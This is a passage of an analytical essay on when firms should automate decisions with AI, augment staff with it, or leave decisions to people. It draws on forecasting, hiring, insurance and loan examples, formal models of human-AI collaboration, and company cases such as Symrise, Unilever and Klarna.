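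A tie with professional forecasters is a high standard, since few managers forecast for a living or track how often they are right. But a firm would have to know which AI to use. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, and four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. The forecasting questions also have definite answers within months, while a firm that decides which product to develop may wait years for an answer and never learns how the rejected products would have sold.

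### Rejected applicants and biased data

The same gap affects hiring, because a firm sees how people perform only if it hires them. Suppose its recruiters have rejected nearly everyone with a long career break and made exceptions only for outstanding candidates. A model trained on the firm's staff records could treat career breaks as irrelevant, or even as a good sign, because the records leave out the ordinary candidates who had one.

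Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this problem by looking at applicants whom a manager passed over one month but who were hired in a later one. Greens in this group stayed about 8% longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, and about 19% longer than the reds. This makes it harder to argue that managers had spotted weak greens and strong yellows. Still, nobody knows how the applicants the firms never hired would have done.

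A hiring model has no data on how rejected applicants would have performed, but managers don't know this either. The missing data therefore weakens confidence in the model without giving a reason to prefer the manager. A firm can learn more by hiring a small random share of the applicants its model would reject and seeing how they perform.

A model trained on historical data can also learn to discriminate. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. Amazon's engineers had trained it on ten years of CVs, most of them from men, and it learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". The engineers removed the effect of particular words but could not be sure that the tool wouldn't find other ways to discriminate.

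Supporters of automation reply that Amazon was able to discover the problem. An employer can run the same CV through a model thousands of times with only the name or sex changed, which it can't do with a manager. If it finds a bias, it can correct the model for every branch at once. Human recruiters aren't neutral either. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 5.98% of survey respondents interviewed by a human reported gender discrimination, compared with 3.30% of those interviewed by the AI. This evidence is weak because only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and the survey measured only perceptions of discrimination.

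An employer can miss bias if it only compares overall results between groups. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* describes Galdón-Clavell's 2026 audit of a public employment service, which covered about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies. The service's partly automated system treated groups equally overall, but this hid disparities by salary, by age and among people who belonged to more than one group. For example, a system could refer men and women to equal numbers of jobs but still send older women mainly to the badly paid ones. A firm can fix a biased model everywhere at once, but the model also applies its bias everywhere until somebody notices.

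### When the target is wrong

Firms choose the outcome a model optimizes, and they tend to choose one they can measure. Length of stay is convenient because it is in the payroll records, but a worker may stay because no other employer wants them. If so, a manager who overrides the test to hire a livelier candidate might serve the firm better than one who follows it.

Hoffman and colleagues had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires, and found no sign that managers gave up length of stay to get more productive workers. At most, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with less than 1% more output, a difference that could easily be chance. Managers who made many exceptions didn't find more outstanding workers either, since even their longest-staying hires left sooner than those of other managers.

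This answers the objection for jobs such as data entry, where output per hour covers much of what the employer wants. It is a weaker answer for a head of research or a branch manager, whose value may lie in training colleagues or refusing a bad deal. Many of the studies pooled by Kuncel and colleagues used supervisors' ratings to measure performance. A model that predicts those ratings well will also reproduce the supervisors' mistakes.

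A supporter of automation can argue that vague goals don't justify relying on human judgement alone. If a firm can't state what it wants from a branch manager, it can't know whether its executives are good at choosing one. But a model would still have a poor target to predict. When the firm can measure only a small part of what it cares about, a model that predicts that part very well may still choose the wrong person.

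### The broken leg

Meehl described the best-known exception to his own argument. Suppose a formula predicts, from years of data, that a professor will almost certainly go to the cinema on Friday, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The observer should ignore the formula, which doesn't account for broken legs because they are so rare.

Managers do sometimes know a decisive fact that the model lacks. A loan officer may learn that an applicant's main customer went bankrupt that morning, or a recruiter that a candidate's reference is forged. But people think they have found such a fact much more often than they have. When managers made exceptions to the hiring test, the workers they hired did worse than the ones they passed over, which would be unlikely if most of the exceptions had rested on decisive facts.

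False alarms can quickly outweigh the benefit of overriding a tool. Suppose a tool makes yes-or-no decisions and is right in 70% of ordinary cases but always wrong when there is a broken leg. A manager overrides it 100 times, and ten of those cases are real broken legs. She corrects the tool's errors in those ten, but in the 90 ordinary cases she turns 63 right decisions into wrong ones and 27 wrong ones into right ones, so her overrides add 26 errors overall. If she had overridden the tool only 20 times, including the same ten broken legs, she would have removed six errors overall.

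The broken-leg case therefore justifies letting managers override the model only for decisive, checkable facts it didn't have. A feeling that a candidate "isn't quite right" would not qualify. Even this narrow power depends on the manager noticing the relevant cases, and whether reviewers catch a machine's errors is a separate question.

Meehl's formula had no place to enter a broken leg, but a newer AI such as a language model can read a note about one and take it into account. Forecasting bots similarly have to deal with events that no formula anticipated. The loan officer may still be the first to hear about the bankruptcy, but she could add it to the file and have the model assess the loan again. This would use her knowledge without asking her to make the decision.

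## The case for dividing decisions by measured performance

Formulas that outperform experts on average across a study may still do worse on some groups of cases. If a bank replaces its loan officers because a model performs better overall, it will make worse decisions in any group where the officers did better. Some researchers therefore think a firm should test the person, the AI and the two together on each kind of task, and choose separately for each.

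Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025), in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*, base the choice between automation and augmentation on two kinds of complementarity. Between-task complementarity means that people are better at some tasks and AI at others. For example, an insurer's software may be better at assessing claims for broken windscreens, while its staff are better at assessing suspicious house fires. Within-task complementarity means that the person and the AI make different errors on the same task. The software might catch an inflated repair bill that an assessor missed, while the assessor recognises a genuine receipt that the software had marked as fake.

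In this model, more between-task complementarity leads a firm to automate more, because it can divide the cases between the person and the AI and let each work alone, while more within-task complementarity leads it to augment more. For augmentation to help, the person and the AI must make different errors, and the person must accept the AI's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong.

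### When advice is worth having

The paper's online appendix, *Roles of AI in Collaboration with Humans*, gives a formula for how often a person who receives advice makes the right decision. With simpler symbols, it is

joint accuracy = p × [h + g(1 − h)] + (1 − p) × h(1 − w)

Here p is the AI's chance of being right and h is the person's chance without advice. The variable g is how often a person who would have been wrong switches to correct advice, and w is how often a person who would have been right switches to wrong advice. The part before the plus sign covers cases where the AI is right, and the rest covers cases where it is wrong.

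Suppose an assessor and an AI each judge 80% of claims correctly. When she would have been wrong on her own, she accepts correct advice 70% of the time, and when she would have been right, she gives in to wrong advice 20% of the time. With the AI's advice, she is right on 94% of claims when the AI is right and 64% when it is wrong, or 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 88% overall.

The best arrangement depends on R, the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so 80% accuracy means odds of 4. The person does better with advice than alone if R is above w/g, and the AI alone does better than the assisted person if R is above (1 − w)/(1 − g). For this assessor, the limits are 0.29 and 2.67, so she should work with the AI unless one of them is much more accurate than the other.

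If she can't tell good advice from bad, g equals w and both limits become 1. There is then no range in which she and the AI should work together, and whichever is more accurate should decide alone. This may be common, since Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues write in *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* that researchers have rarely seen a human-AI pair outperform both of its members.

### An example with 300 claims

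Suppose the insurer has 300 claims to accept or reject and knows how often each arrangement gets them right. All the figures are invented.

| Claims | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI | Best arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 98% | 92% | 97% | AI alone |
| 100 middling | 80% | 80% | 88% | Person with AI |
| 100 hard | 55% | 75% | 72% | Person alone |
| All 300 | 77.7% | 82.3% | 85.7% | Mixed: 87.0% |

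If the insurer uses the best arrangement for each group, it gets 98 + 88 + 75 = 261 claims right, or 87.0%, and its staff work on 200 claims. If staff work with the AI on all 300, the insurer gets 257 right, or 85.7%. The mixed allocation is slightly more accurate, and staff work on a third fewer claims.

Dividing the claims yields only four more correct decisions, and that gain depends on sorting the claims correctly. If 20 of the hard claims look easy and the AI decides them alone, the insurer loses 20 × (0.75 − 0.55) = 4 correct decisions, which cancels the gain. Dividing the claims would still save staff time.

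Advice makes people worse at the hard claims, even though an AI that is right 55% of the time provides some information. If the assessor used advice on these claims as well as she did on the middling ones, her accuracy would rise from 75% to 78%. For it to fall to 72% instead, she has to use the advice less well, for example by accepting 60% of the correct advice and a third of the wrong advice. An insurer could therefore keep the AI's advice away from people who handle hard claims, or try to teach them when to ignore it.

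### The image experiment

Fügener and colleagues tested their model on data from an experiment in August 2019. Each of the 458 people recruited online sorted 100 images, choosing from ten categories, such as "Swiss mountain dog", for each image. One group of 146 worked alone. Another 160 saw the answers of an AI image classifier, which classified 77 of the 100 images correctly. The remaining 152 also saw the classifier's score for how likely each answer was to be correct.

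The researchers used this score to estimate how well people would do on each image, with and without advice. They then calculated which division of the work would be most accurate and simulated it with the answers people had given. With 100 people and 100 images, the best division automated the 64 images on which the AI was most certain. One person with the AI's advice handled each of the next 16, and people without advice handled the 20 on which the AI was least certain. That left 84 people for those 20 images, or about four for each.

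Compared with one unaided person per image, full automation raised accuracy by 8.9 percentage points, advice on every image raised it by 11.7, and the mixed division raised it by 19.5. The mixed division's gain came from dividing the work. Substituting the AI for people added 16.9 points and reassigning the people it freed added 3.0, while advice lowered accuracy by 0.4.

The experiment also helps explain why advice can hurt on hard images. Additional opinions help much less when the same wrong answer has influenced everyone. For an image on which the AI is 30% certain, the researchers' estimates imply that a group of four people working without the AI is right about 68% of the time. A group of four who have all seen the AI's answer is right only about 47% of the time, hardly better than one person who has seen it.

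The best policy varied widely between subgroups of the data. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, over assigning one unaided person to each image.

| Data | AI alone on everything | Advice on everything | Mixed division |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.9 | 11.7 | 19.5 |
| Low between-task complementarity | 9.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| High between-task complementarity | 8.3 | 15.1 | 24.0 |
| Low within-task complementarity | 9.5 | 9.3 | 17.5 |
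| High within-task complementarity | 8.3 | 14.3 | 18.6 |
| AI weaker than the people | −8.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |
| AI stronger than the people | 25.9 | 21.5 | 25.6 |

The mixed division did slightly worse than full automation when the AI was much better than the people, or when both found the same images hard. This was presumably because the researchers had to choose the division from estimates of accuracy. A firm in either position could skip sorting the images and automate everything.

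The researchers also tested whether showing people how certain the AI was helped them use its advice better. People who saw the AI's certainty followed less of the wrong advice but also slightly less of the correct advice, and their accuracy barely changed.

Automation makes more sense when a firm has better uses for its staff than the task in question. In one version of the model, people outperform the AI by at most 10 points on any task, and each person freed by automation adds 10 points of value elsewhere. The firm then automates almost everything, including tasks that people do better.

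The experiment suits the theory unusually well because every image has a known right answer and the 100 images differ only in difficulty. An insurer could build a similar set from old claims with known outcomes, but a company choosing its next chief executive could not.

### When the person and the AI share information

The formula for joint accuracy treats the AI's errors and the person's as unrelated on a task of given difficulty. In practice, a recruiter and an AI often read the same CV, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out what happens when people overlook this.

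They divide the effect of advice into two parts:

effect of advice = value of the AI's information − cost of misusing it

The value of the AI's information is how much the person's error would fall if she combined it perfectly with her own. This can't be negative, because a perfect user would ignore useless advice. But it can be very different from the AI's value when it works alone.

Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. Considered by itself, a flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%. The AI would therefore be of little use alone but very valuable as a second opinion. If it had only examined the same X-ray as the doctor, its opinion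 would add almost nothing.

Information overlap is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. If a bank's model uses ten facts about a borrower and the loan officer knows five of them, the overlap, k, is 0.5. She may also know facts that the model doesn't use.

In the model, the human and the AI each estimate a number, such as how much the bank will lose on a loan. Their error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth. Precision measures how much information an estimate is based on, so higher precision means a smaller error. The prior precision t0 reflects what anyone would know before looking at the case, and tH and tA are the precision that the human and the AI each add. The human working alone has an error of 1/(t0 + tH), and the AI working alone has an error of 1/(t0 + tA).

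The person makes one mistake. She knows how accurate she and the AI each are, but she treats their information as independent, an error that economists call correlation neglect. If T = t0 + tH + tA, her error with the AI's advice is

1/T + 2k·tA/T²

The first term is the error she would have if the information really were independent. The second is a penalty for overlap, partly because shared information is worth less and partly because she counts it twice.

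With t0 = 1, tH = 4 and k = 0.5, the loan officer's error is 1/5 = 0.200 when she decides alone. Advice from an AI of precision 6 lowers her error to 1/11 + 6/121 = 0.140, just below the AI's own error of 0.143. If the AI's precision is 7, her error with advice is 0.132 and the AI's own error is 0.125, so the bank should let the AI decide alone.

The officer still has information that the AI lacks. If she combined her information with the AI's perfectly, her error would be 0.123, which is 0.002 lower than the AI's alone. But counting the shared information twice adds 0.009 to her error, more than her extra information removes.

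Advice from a weak AI can also be worse than none. With an overlap of 0.8 and an AI with precision 1, the officer's error rises from 0.200 without advice to 0.211 with it. The advice adds almost no new information, but she treats it as confirmation of what she already thought.

Amin and colleagues derive exact thresholds for these changes. If the overlap is below 0.5, advice always helps the person. Above 0.5, it helps only if

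tA > (t0 + tH)(2k − 1)

The AI alone beats the assisted person if

tA > [tH − 2k·t0 + √((tH − 2k·t0)² + 8k·tH(t0 + tH))] / 4k

The assisted person can beat both the AI and the unaided person only if the overlap is below ½ + tH/(2(t0 + tH)), which is 0.9 for this loan officer. The table uses the thresholds to show the range of AI precision in which each arrangement is best in her case.

| Overlap | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
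|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Never | Up to 12.9 | Above 12.9 |
| 0.5 | Never | Up to 6.2 | Above 6.2 |
| 0.8 | Up to 3.0 | 3.0 to 4.4 | Above 4.4 |
| 0.95 | Up to 4.0 | Never | Above 4.0 |

### Is automation unavoidable?

The AI alone is best at the end of every row. Amin and colleagues therefore call automation "ultimately unavoidable" if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. As the AI becomes more precise, the person's extra information matters less, but she keeps counting the shared information twice. Eventually the double counting harms her decisions more than her extra information improves them.

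This conclusion depends on her never learning. In the model, automation is never better than assisting a perfect user, because whatever she knows can only help. Amin and colleagues leave learning from experience to future research, but they suggest ways to reduce the mistake. A firm could train its staff, or use an interface that separates what is new in the AI's advice from what the person already knows. Developers could also train the AI to predict what people miss.

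The model also assumes that the overlap stays the same as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues argue that this is roughly true if the AI draws its information at random from a fixed pool, because each new batch then overlaps with the person's knowledge at about the same rate. That would change if the AI gained a new source, such as recordings of meetings. There also has to be some overlap. Without any, the person has nothing to count twice, so she and the AI always do better together than the AI does alone.

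The AI may also use up a fixed pool of information before it reaches the threshold. For example, three-quarters of the loan officer's information might come from files the AI could read and the rest from conversations nobody records. The information she takes from the files then has a precision of 3. If the overlap is 0.5, all the information in the files has a precision of 6, so even an AI that used everything in them would fall short of the 6.2 it needs, and the officer with the AI would remain slightly better than the AI alone. The word "unavoidable" is therefore more accurate for jobs where nearly all the useful information is on file than for jobs where much of it comes from talking to people.

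People may also give an AI's predictions too little weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) report a fact-checking experiment in which people did this, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the rest, together with the AI's prediction. This resembles the division that Fügener, Walzner and Gupta recommend, except that people see the AI's prediction on the cases they decide. Automating the confident cases was valuable, but showing people the prediction on the others had negligible benefit.

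Agarwal and colleagues measured how people responded to the AI's predictions and used the results to estimate how other arrangements would perform, without needing a theory of why people misuse advice. They report that these estimates were accurate for arrangements they had not used to make them, which is good evidence that a firm can choose an arrangement by measurement. Amin and colleagues object that the method assumes a person's chance of being right depends only on the probability the AI assigns to a case. They argue that this assumption usually fails when the person and the AI share information.

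### Who should sort the cases?

In *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019) compared ways of choosing which cases go to the AI. They found that a simple rule based on the AI's own certainty worked well, while people did badly at handling the cases they were sure about and passing on the rest.

The earlier study used 100 images, the same kind of classifier as the later one, and 449 online workers. People working alone were right 71.7% of the time, and the AI alone was right 77.0% of the time. Another group could hand any image to the AI and reached 74.0%, less than if they had handed over every image. When the AI instead passed an image to a person whenever its certainty fell below 71.7%, the average human accuracy, the combined result was 87.0%. The researchers estimated that a perfect division of the images would have given 89.9%. Only three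 of the 146 people who received images from the AI brought the combined result below the AI's accuracy alone.

People were not reluctant to use the AI. In a second experiment, the researchers explained to some participants that a good strategy was to keep an image only when they were certain of the answer. The share of images they handed to the AI rose from 13% to 34%, but accuracy rose only from 74.8% to 76.7%. For another group, the software enforced the strategy by handing over every image a participant was less than certain about. That group reached 77.5% accuracy, which was not meaningfully better than the AI alone.

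Fügener, Grahl and colleagues blame people's poor decisions about what to hand over to AI on poor "metaknowledge", meaning that people are bad at judging what they know. Among images that at least 70% of people classified correctly, participants handed over the harder ones more often. Among more difficult images, their decisions were unrelated to difficulty. They often felt just as certain about images that most people got wrong as they did about easier ones. Showing them the right answer and the AI's answer after every image didn't improve their decisions about what to hand over.

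The AI-led division still worked when the researchers reduced the images' resolution, which cut the AI's accuracy from 77% to 54%. When the AI passed people the images it was less than 50% certain about, accuracy was nine percentage points higher than with the AI alone.

These results have two weaknesses as a guide for firms. First, the participants classified all 100 images and the researchers combined their answers with the AI's afterwards, so the study didn't test how people perform when the AI passes them only the difficult ones. An insurance assessor who sees only hard claims all day may get tired, or may get better at them. Second, the classifier's certainty scores were unusually reliable, averaging 76.9% when it was right 77% of the time. An insurer whose tool was 95% certain about claims it often got wrong would automate claims that it should have sent to an assessor.

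Fügener, Grahl and colleagues also point out that people lose some control when the AI does the sorting. Staff can't correct an error in a claim that never reaches them. If the tool is confidently wrong about one kind of claim, the insurer will find out only by checking some of the claims the tool decided alone.

### How automation changes people's effort

A firm that measures people before introducing a tool may also find that they work differently afterwards. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employee who chooses how much effort to put into gathering information. She puts in less when an AI is likely to make the decision anyway, because her work is less likely to affect the result.

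Suppose the best candidate for a job is worth 100 to the firm, and the hiring manager's favourite is worth 80. These invented figures follow the simplest version of the model. Without an AI, the manager researches the candidates thoroughly and always finds her favourite, so the firm gets 80. The firm then introduces an AI that identifies the best candidate half the time and otherwise leaves the choice to her. If she worked as hard as before, the firm would get 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90.

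But her research now matters only half the time, so she puts in half the effort and finds her favourite in only half the cases left to her. In the other half of those cases, the firm hires nobody and gets nothing. The firm gets 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 80 = 70 on average, which is less than it got without the AI. It benefits only if the AI identifies the best candidate more than 75% of the time.

The manager works harder if she has the final say, but still less than she would without an AI, because she can fall back on its recommendation when she finds nothing. Athey and colleagues therefore conclude that a firm may do better with a less reliable AI than the best one available, because the manager will then pay more attention. If she has the final say, the firm might even choose an AI biased towards options she dislikes, since she will work harder to avoid accepting them.

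Few firms would deliberately buy a worse tool, and they may have a simpler way to keep people putting in effort. In the model, an employer can change only who makes the decision and how good the AI is, but a real employer can also reward good research or check whether anyone did it. Athey told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) that organisations need to change how they motivate people when AI does part of their job. Reduced effort does appear to be a real problem, because people in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment tried less hard when they saw a confident prediction from the AI.

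For the insurer with 300 claims, people's 75% accuracy on hard claims may therefore not last once the AI handles the easy ones. The insurer should test the whole arrangement with real staff before relying on figures for each part.

### Uneven and changing performance

A firm also can't assume that an AI will do well at a task because it does well at a similar one. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) describe AI models as "jagged" because they match experts on many difficult tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. The "easy" images in the allocation model were the ones the AI was most certain about, and staff might not have picked the same ones. A firm that automates whatever its staff find easy could therefore choose the wrong tasks.

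In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents completed tasks without human help. The estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs (the process that produces a new model), but only 25% for writing the code that runs a finished model for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). A manager could easily have put both tasks under "engineering" and set one policy for them. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

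The success rates are also changing quickly. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 23% of the time in March 2026 and 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. If a company had divided its work using the March rates, those rates would have been badly out of date by October.

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a report from the evaluation organisation METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the abilities AI uses in AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

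OpenAI's figures cover agents working alone, which is only one of the three arrangements a firm has to compare. They don't show how often OpenAI's researchers would succeed at the same tasks without an agent, or how much better they would do with one. An agent that completes only 25% of tasks unaided could still save an engineer hours of work, or it could add hours of repairs.

The approach works best for decisions that a firm makes often and can check soon afterwards. An insurer can test each new version of its software on last year's claims in an afternoon. A firm needs years to find out whether it chose the right new products, and by then it will probably be using a different AI.

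## The case that automation and augmentation cannot be separated

Raisch and Krakowski think that automation and augmentation lead to each other. When people and AI work on a task together, the firm can learn how to automate it, and automating it can create joint work in the tasks around it. They think a firm misses this when it compares a person, a tool and the two together, because the test shows only which does best on one task at one time. They conclude that a firm can't settle on either approach for good.

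Raisch and Krakowski take this idea from paradox theory, a branch of management research about demands that conflict but also depend on each other. Automation and augmentation conflict because a firm has to choose one of them for a given task at a given time. People within the firm may also disagree, since owners want savings and managers want to keep their jobs. They look across several years and several tasks to see how automation and augmentation depend on each other.

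### From joint work to automation and back

When nobody can state the rules for a task, experts can work with a learning system, correct its errors and eventually produce a model that works without them. JP Morgan Chase automated its assessment of job candidates this way, after its HR managers spent a year refining the predictors.

Master perfumers at the fragrance company Symrise worked for two years with an AI system that searched a database of 1.7 million fragrances for links between groups of customers and combinations of ingredients. The perfumers confirmed some links, rejected others and added their own. Symrise then considered the system reliable enough to generate ideas alone. It now takes a customer's requirements and searches for new formulas faster and more widely than a perfumer could.

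Raisch and Krakowski expect this kind of automation to last only while conditions stay the same. If JP Morgan Chase starts to need data-science skills that its past bankers lacked, its HR managers will have to work with the system again, at least until they have revised it.

The return to joint work is a prediction, however. Raisch and Krakowski don't describe JP Morgan Chase or Symrise going back to it, so their cases show only the move from joint work to automation.

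Even that move depends on a broad meaning of "augmentation". The HR managers spent their year choosing predictors, which one could call developing the software. Experts also help programmers write the rules for expense claims. If such help counts as augmentation, joint work comes before almost all automation by definition. A more interesting finding would be that firms that first made decisions jointly ended up with better automated systems than firms that automated from the start, but the cases don't include that comparison.

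### Joint work around an automated step

Automating one step at Symrise changed the steps before and after it. The perfumers now enter the customer's objectives and constraints into the system, look at the formulas it produces and often adjust what they entered. They then choose a formula by smell and experience, and refine it with the system's help. They may go through hundreds of rounds, for example to try different doses of an ingredient.

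More recent evidence of this effect comes from Anthropic's study of its own workforce. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August 2026 AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. People had trouble keeping up, and even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

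Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in sessions with Claude waiting for a person's input. The share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. One design team wrote short texts for the website, such as greetings, until AI took over that work in the spring. The team then moved to writing prompts and tests for Claude.

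Anthropic is an unusual employer, since it makes the agents and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to use them for everything. But Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, also found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles. Faisal's *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (2026) reports that some of these companies moved staff to reviewing code, judging sales prospects or making strategic decisions, which had become bottlenecks because coding was so much faster. The researchers chose the companies for their variety, so the interviews don't show how common this is. People may also do some of the new work without AI. Still, the findings support the view that automating one step can increase the demand for people in the next.

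### Two harmful cycles and a remedy

Raisch and Krakowski warn that a firm can get stuck if it concentrates on either automation or augmentation. A firm that automates to cut costs pushes its competitors to do the same. Prices fall, and none of them keeps an advantage. Meanwhile, the firm's experts leave or lose their skills, so fewer people there know how to change the automated process. The firm becomes dependent on that process and has even less reason to bring people back.

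A firm that concentrates on augmentation may instead keep investing in projects that fail. Joint work between people and AI takes a lot of expert time, and the firm must learn anew on each project because it can't simply copy the last one. People also bring their biases into the work, so the results are never fully consistent or reliable. The projects are complex and uncertain, and they often fail. Managers who have already spent heavily may then spend more to justify the original decision, which leads to more failures and possibly still more spending.

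Earlier research supports some parts of these cycles, but Raisch and Krakowski don't follow any firm through either one. The augmentation cycle also seems to depend more on managers' stubbornness than on augmentation, since stubbornness can also lead people to keep funding a failing automation project.

The proposed remedy is to use both automation and augmentation while people remain responsible for the whole process. Managers first have to accept that they can't choose one permanently. They then use each where it has an advantage, and use the results of one to question the other. At Symrise, the system searches without the perfumers because their habits would narrow the search, and the perfumers then judge what it finds. In hiring, a recruiter could rate an applicant before seeing the model's score. This would reduce the risk that a model that has learned the recruiter's prejudice appears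 to confirm it.

Responsibility matters in this plan because somebody has to notice when the two disagree and decide what to do. Raisch and Krakowski cite experiments in which people responsible for the overall process checked more carefully and considered more information. But a person can be responsible for a process without approving every case. A head of recruitment, for example, could be answerable for 10,000 automated rejections while reading only a sample.

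Unilever is one of their examples of the remedy, because it kept people responsible for the whole hiring process while automating one part and augmenting another. Besides the £1 million annual saving, it reportedly saved 70,000 person-days of interviewing and assessment. The two figures are hard to reconcile, because they imply a saving of only about £14 per person-day. That would be a more believable cost per hour, so the 70,000 may originally have been in hours.

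At the investment bank UBS, software took over reading and carrying out clients' requests for fund transfers, each of which had taken a banker 45 minutes. The bankers used the time saved to develop trading strategies with a second AI tool. Raisch and Krakowski see this as automation freeing time for augmentation. But the two tasks were separate, and a bank that considered each on its own could have made the same choices.

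All four cases come from press and company accounts, and Raisch and Krakowski did not study the firms directly. Companies like to publicise successful projects, so these accounts are a poor guide to how often the approach works. The cases show that firms can combine automation and augmentation, but not that firms that do so perform better than firms that favour one.

### When augmentation extends automation

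Raisch and Krakowski hope that combining automation and augmentation will also benefit employees, who could hand over the tasks they do worse than machines and learn more demanding ones. Tschang and Almirall (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence as Augmenting Automation*, agree that AI can both assist and replace people, but they think that firms use it mainly to extend automation and that skilled work may shrink as a result.

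In their account, a firm first divides its work into modules that software can control and connect. AI then takes over modules that older software couldn't handle. It can often do this because developers have turned a skilled judgement into a pattern-recognition problem. People do the rest. Some of that work is highly skilled, but some is left to them only because AI can't do it yet.

Suppose a bank gives an underwriter a tool that checks income, values the property and looks for fraud. She still decides whether to approve the loan, so the bank can call this augmentation. But the bank has divided her job into four parts and automated three of them. If the system records her decisions, the bank can use them as training data to automate the approval decision too.

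The interviews in *Working with AI* show a similar pattern. Coding agents augmented employees in sales, operations and finance by helping them build their own software. But Faisal reports that, of about 100 examples the researchers could classify, 80% automated something people had done by hand, such as updating spreadsheets or chasing documents.

Tschang and Almirall expect fewer mid-skilled jobs, with the remaining work either highly skilled or low-skilled but hard to turn into a routine. They also expect the highly skilled teams to be small. Economists found a similar loss of mid-skilled jobs in earlier waves of computerisation. But Tschang and Almirall's evidence on AI comes from published cases of heavily digital firms, which they call an extreme form of organisation. These cases show how skilled work could shrink, but they don't establish how much of it will.

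The effect probably varies by occupation. Anthropic (2026) calculated what would remain of different jobs without the tasks people already give to Claude. Those tasks need more education than average, so the remaining work would be less skilled overall. Travel agents, for example, would lose complicated planning and keep selling tickets and collecting payments. Property managers' work would instead become more skilled, because they would lose bookkeeping and keep negotiating contracts. This is only a thought experiment, because workers might also take on new tasks.

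### What a task-by-task comparison misses

A firm that compares people and AI on each task already has a reason to switch between them when the results change. If the bank's hiring model gets worse, the next test will show it and the bank can return the decisions to its managers. Paradox theory adds to this explanation only if today's choice affects what the firm will be able to do later.

For example, suppose that a bank hires 100 people a year. Its managers alone choose 62 who turn out well, its current tool chooses 60, and the two together choose 61. A test of current performance would favour the managers alone. But suppose that a year of joint work would improve the tool enough to choose 68. If the bank worked jointly for one year and then automated, it would make 61 + 4 × 68 = 333 good hires over five years, compared with 310 if the managers worked alone. The figures are invented, but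 a firm that looks only at current performance could easily make the mistake of leaving its managers to work alone. It could also make the opposite mistake, by automating a task and losing the skills it needs to revise the tool.

Testing each step alone can also mislead. If a perfumer can smell 40 formulas a week, a system that generates 200 a week won't produce five times as many good perfumes. The firm has to test the whole process, including the backlog of formulas waiting for the perfumer.

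Neither problem makes automation and augmentation inseparable. A firm could include future learning, lost skills and bottlenecks in its comparison and still choose one approach for a particular task. Raisch and Krakowski offer little guidance for that comparison. They write that joint work "sometimes" allows automation later, but they don't say how long this will take or which tasks will need people again, so almost any sequence of changes would fit their theory. Their prediction that firms using both approaches will outperform firms that emphasise one is easier to test, but they don't compare such firms.

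### Klarna's return to human customer service

Klarna, the Swedish payments company, seems to be an example of a firm going back on automation. According to *Klarna zwolniła 700 pracowników* ("Klarna laid off 700 employees") (Chum, 2026), it moved customer service to AI and hundreds of people lost their jobs, but it then found that it needed experts for complicated cases.

Sina's *瑞典金融科技公司Klarna：AI帮助公司员工人数缩减40%* (2026) reports that Klarna's chief executive attributed the company's 40% fall in staff partly to AI and partly to people leaving during a hiring freeze. So AI did not replace everyone who left, and Klarna's return to human experts doesn't mean that it reversed the whole reduction.

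Klarna is also a doubtful example of a paradox. Raisch and Krakowski expect firms to move back from automation when conditions change, but Klarna seems to have found that some cases had been too hard for its AI all along. If software answers the simple questions and people answer the complicated ones, the firm has divided the work by performance, as the task-by-task view recommends. Those people's work is augmented only if they use AI for it.

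Klarna is also still pursuing automation. In a November press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), it announced a personal assistant that finds and buys products and handles returns and bookings.

### What the Anthropic Economic Index shows

The Anthropic Economic Index is a longer record of how people move between the two modes. Anthropic samples conversations with Claude and has Claude classify them into five types of interaction, without revealing what any individual wrote. Anthropic sorts these types into two groups.

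- Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little further discussion, and feedback loops, in which the user responds to the result and Claude tries again. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual.
- Augmentation covers task iteration, in which the user and Claude develop the work together, validation, in which Claude gives feedback on the user's work, and learning, in which it explains something.

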